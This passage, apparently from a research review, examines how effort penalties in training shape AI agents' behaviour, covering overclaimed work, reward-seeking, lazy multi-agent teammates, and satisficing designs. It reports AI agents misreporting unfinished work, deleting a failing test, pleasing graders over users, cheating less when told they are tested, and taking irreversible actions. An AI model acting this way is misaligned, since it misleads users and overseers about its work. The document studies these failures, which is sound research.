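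These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Counting touched files also overstates how much was read, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the model read less than half of the lines.

Figures from real sessions are much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model flagged sessions in which the agent oversold its success, and marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one case, an agent deleted a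 failing test it was supposed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

The two studies are compatible because Smyth and colleagues counted every undisclosed gap in tasks where skipping work is tempting, while Zhang counted only the worst cases across all kinds of work. Zhang's figures can't be used to rank models, since each model worked on a different and non-random set of sessions.

### What developers report about their own models

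When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes how they tested it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, people who tried the model before its release complained that it stopped early, paused to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic also had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview reported that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, with internal evidence that it was aware of taking a shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

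The card also gives examples of skipped checks. Anthropic's staff picked them by hand from about 5,600 sessions, so they don't show how common such lapses are. In one example, a user asked for an indicator showing which language the app's dictation feature was using. Opus 4.8 left the indicator out of one screen and said this was because the screen had no language picker, which it had not checked. When the user asked about the omission, the model looked at the code and found that dictation on that screen did use a language setting.

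Opus 4.8 looks better in Anthropic's formal tests. One test asks questions about code where the obvious answer is wrong and finding the right one requires tracing a value through several files. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to get every question right, while its predecessor got 25% wrong. When asked to summarise flawed coding work, Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic describes these tests as simple and short, and expects such failures mostly in long sessions. A model could therefore do very well on the tests and still stop early in daily use.

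Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, examines two cases in which the model stopped early. In one, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a collection of papers. The model made a single tool call, said there were no relevant papers and stopped, with 2.43 million tokens left in its budget. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short phrases, and the phrases referred to an exhausted token budget. In the other case, a long programming session, the phrases referred to tiredness. The model mentioned neither an exhausted budget nor tiredness in its visible text.

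This is weak evidence about motives, because the translation tool's output is sometimes fabricated. If its account of the search was accurate, the model stopped to save tokens when it wasn't close to running out. Training under tight token limits could plausibly teach such a habit, but Anthropic doesn't trace the behaviour to any part of the training.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the card, bases its list of failures on 886 internal sessions and highlights skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Later cards describe similar problems. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among misaligned behaviours in coding work, and that Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can repeat other agents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 nevertheless reports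 no new concerning alignment properties, so the company does not appear to regard this as a new kind of risk.

### Whether an effort cost is to blame

An agent that reads 10 files and reports reading 50 behaves as the calculation predicts, but that doesn't establish that it learned to do so from a penalty on effort. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 say that the models went through substantial further training after learning from a broad mix of data. The cards' summaries of that training mention no such penalty, but they don't describe the reward in enough detail to rule one out.

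Some developers of coding agents do use one. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a 4-billion-parameter coding agent whose successful attempts earn full reward up to a free allowance of N tokens. Beyond that, an attempt of n tokens earns

1 − α × ln(n/N)

With α = 0.1, a successful attempt twice as long as the allowance earns 0.93. The penalty is gentle and doesn't apply to failures. This design makes sense for a software repair that a program can test, but would be much riskier for a file review that a grader judges by the final report. *FrogNano* shows that such penalties are in use, but gives no evidence about whether the models in the overclaiming study were trained with one.

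Smyth and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is specification gaming, in which graders reward convincing reports and may mark down honest admissions. They note that OpenAI blamed this for its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions. The second is that the training tasks were too easy. If models always did the work they reported during training, the reward never distinguished finishing from claiming to have finished, and the difference appeared only when users assigned longer tasks.

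Neither explanation requires a penalty for effort, although both work better if effort has some drawback, which could be indirect. For example, an agent that reads every file may run out of turns or have more chances to make a mistake. Smyth and colleagues also cite controlled studies in which training on short episodes led agents to stop early even when they had more turns available.

An experiment in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card supports the idea that graders reward appearances. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked in certain coding environments from its training. The model then made fewer statements about following instructions and about its own good conduct, and its reward fell, which shows that some of the graders rewarded how the model described its work. The effect was mainly on style, and the model tested differed somewhat from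 the released version.

OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train it on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. It is unclear whether the remedy helped, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that one stopped halfway through a task that was merely tedious.

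Overconfidence may explain some skipped checks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. An agent this optimistic would see little value in checking its answer, even if checking took no effort. But overconfidence is a poor explanation when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because its working text shows which files it opened.

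Another possibility is that models lose track of long instructions or have learned to prefer short answers. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked the older model GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When also told to be as thorough as possible, it wrote 988, so it was evidently able to write the full essay. The study can't identify the cause because it used so few prompts and had no access to the model's training.

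Some coding agents also do more than they were asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. A general preference for low effort would not predict this. It fits better with agents that pursue whatever seems likely to count as success, which can lead them to do less than the user asked in one task and more in another.

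### Experiments that vary the pressure

If agents skip work because effort is penalised, they should skip more when the penalty rises and the grader stays the same. Some experiments approximate this test by using instructions to put pressure on agents.

*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace in which language-model agents buy and sell. When the instructions included sales targets and deadlines, the agents tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times, up from 71. All five tested models did this more often, though the instructions didn't tell them to break the rules. The agents also made more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457, so attempts per 100 deals rose only from 4.9 to 5.6. Much of the increase may simply come from the agents being more active. The experiment added targets and deadlines together, so it can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of pressure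 to sell.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents planned trips under a list of requirements. They met fewer requirements when the task was longer or their tools were less reliable. They could still produce itineraries that looked workable but ignored the user's explicit requests. Longer tasks and unreliable tools also make planning harder, so the drop may reflect reduced ability rather than a choice to save effort.

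A finer scale of pressure would help to separate the effect of effort from that of difficulty. *PropensityBench* (2025) divides each kind of pressure into 11 levels. For deadlines, the levels run from no deadline, through months, hours and minutes, to one that has already passed. Another kind of pressure raises the cost of the safe tools while keeping them available, which is close to requiring more effort to use them. If misconduct rose steadily with that cost while the task stayed the same, difficulty would be a less likely explanation.

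All these experiments change the instructions given to an already trained model, so they can show how an agent reacts to a deadline but not where its habits came from. Chen and colleagues' coding agent is better evidence of that, because during training it learned to quit, and only when its reward included the factor for turns. But that experiment measured quitting, not false reports. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same fallible grader and different effort weights, then compare each copy's final reports with its tool calls.

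### Idle members of a team

An agent can also save effort by leaving the work to another agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the *lazy agent* problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, which studied agents that learn from one joint reward. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual form, in which one agent is active and the other does nothing.

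When agents share a reward, one can learn to leave the work to another even if effort isn't penalized. If one agent completes the task alone, its idle partner gets the same reward, so training reinforces the idleness along with the work. If the partner starts to help, its clumsy early attempts may get in the way and lower the reward for both. Sunehag and colleagues addressed this by training a network that splits the estimated value of the team's situation into a sum of values, one for each agent. Each agent then learns from an estimate of its own part in the result.

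An effort penalty makes idleness more attractive, especially if the agents share the reward. Suppose ten agents split a reward of 1 equally, and one agent can raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points by working, for a penalty of 0.05. Its work raises the team's expected reward by 0.2, but its own share rises by only 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so it scores higher by staying idle.

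Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same problem in a pair of language-model agents solving mathematics problems. One agent planned and monitored the work, and the other was supposed to do the reasoning. They took turns and received a reward only for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank response or copied what the planner had written.

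The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one step and checking how much the next step changed. Both agents had influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence shrank as training went on. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. That is a difference of three problems out of 500, which is too small to mean much, so the influence measurements are the stronger evidence.

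Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training algorithm, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed and get the same advantage, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short attempt's turns three times as strongly. The reward has no penalty for effort, but the division acts like one, and early in training attempts with an idle agent tended to be shorter.

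The paper also argues that the division favours short attempts over long ones when both fail. Its formula seems to imply the opposite, because it would penalise each turn of the short failure more. The bias towards fewer turns should therefore be strongest on problems that the team usually solves.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it, so the shared reward or something else must also have contributed. Still, this is some of the best evidence that training can produce low effort through an unintended penalty. A designer who finds an idle agent should check both the reward and how the training code averages over turns and tokens.

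### Work passed to subagents and users

Many coding agents can start *subagents*, agents that take on part of the job and report back. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 times on the same five reviews, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Using subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than in incomplete reviews without subagents.

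An agent that delegates work may not know what was skipped, because a subagent's summary may not mention it. The main agent can check, but checking also takes effort. In one session from the Opus 4.8 card, a user asked the model to watch several proposed code changes and fix any that failed their tests. Opus 4.8 assigned the watching to subagents, which stopped after one round. It kept reporting that it was monitoring the changes, and the user found the failures. In principle, an agent could also save effort by building a more capable agent to do its work, which would be far more consequential.

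An honest agent can still leave work to the user. Anthropic gave two models a script that averaged the ages of 42 people but counted the two with no recorded age as 0 years old. Both were asked to add the median. Opus 4.8 fixed the error, explained the change and said how to undo it. Mythos 5 left the error in place, mentioned that it lowered both the average and the median, and offered to change it. Some users may prefer an agent that doesn't alter more than they asked for, but Mythos 5's response requires them to decide whether they want the fix and send another message to get it.

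An effort penalty that leaves out the user's time encourages the agent to pass work to the user by asking questions. The designer can penalize questions, but too high a penalty makes the agent guess. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of 1 and the agent has a 70% chance of guessing right, it will guess whenever the penalty for a question is more than 0.3.

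## What the agent learns from an effort cost

An agent that learned to guess because questions carried a penalty will keep guessing after the designer removes the penalty, at least until further training changes it. The score is used only to train the agent's network, which then runs without it. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot loses 3 points if its battery runs flat, but the trained policy only has to recharge when the battery is low. It doesn't need to represent the 3 points or the idea of a score.

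Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that even a system as large as a language model can reliably take highly rewarded actions without having any internal concept of reward. A reward makes some behaviour more common in training, but several different things inside the agent could produce it.

### Four things a cost could leave behind

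Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for a successful repair and pays 0.01 per step. It could run an extra check that takes 10 steps and raises its chance of success by five percentage points. The check costs 0.1 and adds 0.05, so the agent learns to skip it. Training might have given the agent any of the following:

- a habit of short solutions, which it follows without weighing anything up
- a trade-off, in which it compares the cost of the steps with what they would gain
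- an aim of using little effort for its own sake
- an aim of pleasing the grader, which it expects to mark down long attempts

All four get the same training score and lead the agent to skip the check, but they should lead to different behaviour when something changes.

| What the agent learned | The user says a step now costs only 0.001 | A chance appears to leave the repair to someone else | The agent learns that graders now reward long checks |
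|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of short solutions | Skips the check | Does the repair as usual | Skips the check |
| Trade-off that tracks the cost | Runs the check | Compares the cost and chance of success of each option | Skips the check |
| Low effort for its own sake | Skips the check | Leaves the repair to someone else | Skips the check |
| Pleasing the grader | Runs it only if it thinks the grader's price has changed too | Does whatever it expects the grader to prefer | Runs the check |

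These are idealised cases, and a real agent could have a mixture of them. Most designers probably want the trade-off, but a fixed effort cost is a poor way to teach it. If every training task subtracts 0.01 from the reward per step, the agent never sees a different penalty and gains nothing by attending to its size. A language model might still respond when a user says that extra steps matter little, because other training taught it to follow instructions.

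Retraining the agent with the cost set to zero may not help quickly either. Without the cost, the check raises the average score by 0.05, but the agent has to try it before training can reinforce it. If the agent runs the check in one attempt out of a thousand, and the training method compares eight attempts at a time, fewer than one group in a hundred will include the check.

### When the learned goal is the wrong one

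*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend, because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training. The agent that followed a bad guide through the coloured spheres is one example. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave a well-known early example using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway. The agent had been correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but running to the end had always earned the same reward.

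An effort cost can create a similar coincidence. Suppose every repair in training takes fewer than 20 steps, so that "finish the repair" and "stop by step 20" always go together. The agent then gets a repair that needs 60 steps and is certain to succeed. At 0.01 per step, finishing scores 0.4 and giving up at step 20 scores −0.2, but an agent that learned to stop by step 20 will still give up. Checking the break-even point would not reveal this problem, because the weight is fine and the training tasks are too alike.

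An agent that gives up in this way doesn't need to know that a grader exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, or specification gaming, from *reward-seeking*, since people often confuse the two. A reward-seeking agent reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles because this earns points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that could cheat on its tests, but refrains only because it expects a grader to notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

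A reward-seeking agent would be hard to spot from its effort alone, because it might write short answers where it expects a length penalty and long ones where it expects the grader to reward detail.

### Evidence that training can teach agents to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure reward-seeking. They train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and style guides. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and compare the results:

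gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it uses that style when the users prefer it

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe a conflict between these preferences because a helpful model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want. This happened in the team's early experiments, where the documents described only one party's preference at a time.

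The team tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run with no safety training. One test forces the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

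| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. The later version therefore kept its promise mostly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership did not. Before reading any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition.

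Across 14 coding tests that measured style, the models also favoured the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied in strength between tests. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, so the models were not just becoming more sensitive to documents in general. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

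This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants, but not that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This course project tested only one model, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on how its developers trained it.

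The experiments concern coding style and honesty, so they bear only indirectly on effort. The same method could be applied to effort by teaching one copy of the agent that graders want brief work and users want thorough work, and teaching the other copy the reverse. If each copy then did as much work as it had been taught graders want, the length penalty would have taught the agent something about graders, not just a habit of being brief.

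### Which habits spread

A designer also wants to know which of the four results a training run makes more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

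Suppose a training run allows 1,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times, and so can a general strategy. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 10 times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

If the developer applies the same length penalty in every environment, brevity, like reward-seeking, increases reward in all of them. The agent might then carry brevity further than the developer wanted, for example from routine repairs to open-ended research. This extends the prediction about reward-seeking to a different trait, so it would need its own test.

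The agent's reason for being brief may matter too. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a model of training in which a well-rewarded attempt strengthens both the behaviour and the motivation that produced it, and both carry over to similar tasks. On this view, an agent that stops early because the job is done and one that stops early because it expects a length penalty would learn different things from the same reward. The model is useful for thinking about the problem, but it is hard to apply when nobody can reliably observe an agent's motivation.

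### Coding agents that keep working

Many current agents keep working after they could have stopped, which we wouldn't expect if training had given them a general preference for doing little. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) recorded a coding agent's changes after every step and later ran each version through the benchmark's hidden tests to find when the agent had first fixed the bug and how long it kept going afterwards. The table covers successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects.

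| Model | Median step of first correct repair | Median steps after that | Median share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps on checking, such as running tests, and most of the rest on looking through the code. In between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and the run ended in failure.

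Not all of this work was wasted, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Python bugs. Its first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct repair, or about 36% of all runs, so an agent that always stopped after its first edit would have solved about eight percentage points fewer. A cost per step would reduce some of the unnecessary checking but could also remove the work that fixed those additional bugs.

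### Agents that act when they should not

Some agents make changes when there is nothing to fix. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, which was also the least work. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation.

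The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

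The agents did much better only when the instruction asked them to look for the bug first and also made it clear that changing nothing could be a success. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more room to reason had no significant effect.

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this from training tasks that nearly always required a change. If so, they learned to edit the code much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level. The study did not vary the training, so this explanation is plausible but not confirmed.

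The same models also did too little. Another 150 cases started from a weaker model's failed repair, so the bug still needed fixing. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged 71% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77%. The instruction that had worked best when bugs had already been fixed raised these figures to 81% and 94%. The bugs were fairly hard, and the models solved only about a quarter of them even without the failed repair. Still, a single preference for doing little or a lot can't easily explain both sets of results. The agents seem to have been poor at telling whether the work was finished.

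*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement more broadly, with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing piece of information or a broken tool. The agent should do one task and either decline the other or ask a question about it. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

This scoring gives no credit to an agent that always acts or one that always declines. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both tasks right with probability

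p × (1 − p)

which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. The combined score counts failures to act as well as failures to decline, so a low score doesn't mean that a model was too eager.

Some agents detected the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo. When a user asked one agent to cancel a flight and book another, it cancelled the first flight before finding that it couldn't book the second. By the time it told the user, the original seat was gone. A penalty for each step could make such mistakes more common if the agent saves a step by not checking availability first, though it could also discourage needless actions.

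These studies are evidence against the idea that current agents are simply lazy. Agents left files unread in about two-thirds of the long reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, but many coding agents keep checking repairs that already work. The studies don't show whether developers trained the models with effort costs.

### Effort that depends on the situation

A model can also change how long it works for reasons largely unrelated to the length of the task. Goodhart Labs, which is developing a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, reported an example in November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 Tries Less on Some Hard Tasks When a Shortcut is Available*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked for an average of 3.9 minutes when a shortcut was available and 12.3 minutes when it was not, although it rarely used the shortcut.

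None of the simple accounts explains this well. A fixed habit of short solutions would have produced similar times in both conditions, and an agent that prioritised saving effort above all should have taken the shortcut. The model may have treated the shortcut as a sign that the task was flawed or was a test, but the times alone aren't enough to establish that. A few long runs can also heavily affect an average, and the minutes include waiting for programs to finish.

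Some separate evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 reacts to signs of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, also from Goodhart Labs, with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and, because such tests are expensive, tried only this change to the prompt, which had been the most informative in an earlier post. If the effect holds up, a designer who measures an agent's effort in an obvious test may get a misleading picture of how it behaves elsewhere.

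### What a designer can control

The specified effort cost determines which behaviour scores best on the training tasks, but not how the agent will spend effort on tasks unlike them, even if the cost is well weighted and the agent behaves perfectly throughout training.

A designer can make some of the unwanted lessons less likely by changing the tasks. If the penalty per step varies between tasks and the agent can see it, a fixed habit of short solutions will lose points whenever the penalty is low. Adding repairs that need 60 steps makes the rule "stop by step 20" lose points, and adding reports of bugs that no longer exist makes "always edit the code" lose points too.

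This won't work as well against an agent that has learned to please the grader. It can notice that the penalty for effort has changed, and work for 60 steps or leave correct code alone depending on which the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training on a wider range of tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because an agent that predicts the grader correctly will score well on all of them.

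## Asking for enough instead of the least

Penalising effort changes which behaviour scores highest, but training still pushes the agent towards the highest score. A designer who only wants a job done reasonably well could try asking for that instead. There are several ways to do this, and people often confuse them with asking for low effort.

### One pink car

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses the example of asking a very capable agent to paint one car pink. Most people would want it to paint the car and stop, which could mean any of four things:

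- *Low effort*: the agent uses few steps, little energy or little computation.
- *Low impact*: the agent changes little in the world apart from the car.
- *A bounded goal*: the request covers one car and a limited time, and a second pink car earns nothing.
- *Mild optimisation*: the agent pursues the goal without pushing towards extreme solutions, so a decent coat of paint is good enough.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. Sending one command that makes a factory paint every car in the city takes little effort but has a large impact. An agent that tries to reduce its side effects to exactly zero could work enormously hard at it, and would be likely to find any mistake in how the designer measured them. A mild optimiser would be less likely to find such a mistake, so low impact and mild optimisation work better together than either does alone.

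### Why a bounded goal does not bound effort

Suppose the agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink at the deadline and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, so the agent seems to have no reason to continue after the first.

But the agent can't be certain that the first car is pink. Its camera might be faulty, or the paint might peel. If it is 99.9% sure, painting a spare car might raise the chance of success to 99.99%. That adds 0.0009 to its expected score, and if the score doesn't penalize effort, any gain justifies any amount of work. The agent could then guard the garage, buy a second camera, and so on.

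*Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the same point with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. A broomstick scores 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock. The cauldron soon looks full, but another bucket always makes success very slightly more likely, so the broomstick keeps pouring until it floods the workshop.

A penalty for effort would stop the extra work. If the penalty for painting a spare car is 0.01, the agent has no reason to paint one for a gain of 0.0009. However, the designer then has to choose the right weight for the penalty and count all the relevant effort, a difficulty that a bounded goal seemed to avoid.

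### Accepting anything above a threshold

A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. In Arbital's version, the broomstick may carry out any plan that has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It gains nothing by raising the chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

The threshold's weakness is that it permits extreme plans as readily as modest ones. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability. Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, argues that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. If it has to make one paperclip and can do so by pressing a button, it may press the button, or it may take over the world first and then press it. Building a maximiser to do the job could also meet the threshold.

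A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the order in which it considers plans. It will probably behave well if it starts with ordinary plans and takes the first one that meets the threshold, but the threshold doesn't make it search in that order.

Researchers have applied thresholds to language models in a limited form. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, a method that steers a model's choice of each token as it writes. The designer names one quality to maximise, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum for others, such as harmlessness. To show that a minimum can be enough, the researchers sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score further would have gained little.

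With a minimum set for harmlessness, SITAlign beat an earlier method, which adds up weighted rewards, by 22.3% on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. But it still maximises helpfulness, so it isn't a full satisficer, and errors in the helpfulness score could still skew its responses. Its treatment of secondary qualities is useful to a designer who cares about effort. The paper lists verbosity among the qualities that a model could keep within acceptable limits, much as RecGPT-Mobile's token budgets did, instead of minimising them.

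### Aiming at a target

Armstrong's *doubly bounded satisficer* has both a minimum and a maximum for the expected amount of what it is asked to produce. If the expected number of pink cars must be between 0.95 and 1.05, painting every car in the city no longer qualifies. But the maximum limits only what the designer counts. An agent that paints one car and then takes over the garage to protect it still expects about one pink car, so it meets the goal.

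Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed a related approach, in which the agent aims to make the average of some quantity equal a target. They call the target an *aspiration*. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates it with a robot that buys apples. Suppose the household wants 2.5 apples per trip on average. The robot can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy either three or six. The algorithm picks one option that falls short of the target and one that exceeds it, then chooses between them at random with the right odds:

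5/6 × 3 apples + 1/6 × 0 apples = 2.5 apples

A maximiser would buy six apples every time, and a satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 might too, but nothing in the aspiration-based robot's goal favours doing so. Heitzig and colleagues prove that their algorithm hits the target exactly if the target is achievable and the robot's model of the world is correct. However, this robot does nothing on one trip in six, which suits only a household that cares about the average over many weeks.

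An agent can also meet a target on average through outcomes that are each disastrous. If its target is to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with odds that make the expected temperature equal the target. Heitzig and colleagues give this example, and their algorithm favours intermediate actions for this reason.

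Many different policies can meet the same target, so the designer can use further criteria to choose a safe one. This is difficult even in small examples. SatisfIA, the volunteer project behind this work, considers an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One criterion was meant to prevent extreme actions by keeping the agent's remaining target moderate, but the agent harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. Under another criterion, which penalised extreme harvests directly, the agent idled for four days and then had to rush, like the walking robot that waited and then sprinted. When the two criteria were added together, the agent still harvested six apples on the first day.

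The project concludes that an agent should choose its actions at random, using such criteria to make some more likely than others, rather than minimise the criteria.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Their guarantee requires a model of the task with a finite number of states, in which the agent never returns to a state it has left. They ran numerical tests only in small random environments with two actions per step. SatisfIA also assumes that people write the decision algorithm by hand, which rules out agents whose decisions come from a single large neural network, including most current language-model agents.

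### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is a more precise way to limit how hard an agent optimises. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes it. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by the proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%.

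This limits the harm the agent can do even if the proxy is badly wrong. Let D(a) be the chance that a person would take action a. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and scales up the chances of the rest by 1/q, so that they again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

chance that the quantilizer takes a ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Multiplying each action's chance by the harm it does, and adding up over all actions, gives

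expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from ordinary behaviour ÷ q

If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million risk of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 1% has a risk of at most one in ten thousand. The risk is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top hundredth. A maximiser has no such limit, because it will take a disastrous action every time if that action has the highest score.

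Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best possible strategy in one sense. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, if a designer knows only that ordinary behaviour keeps the true harm within some limit on average, no other strategy with the same guarantee about harm gets a higher proxy score.

The derivation assumes that harm is never negative, and the bound can fail without that assumption. Suppose the proxy leaves out a benefit of 1,000 from half of all ordinary actions and a loss of 1,000 from the other half. These cancel out, so the average harm of ordinary behaviour is zero, and the bound of a hundred times that average is also zero. If the top hundredth of actions comes entirely from the harmful half, however, the quantilizer loses 1,000 on average. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the unmeasured effects have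 no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. An agent that maximised the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy, and they did better than the maximiser on the true objective in all three tasks.

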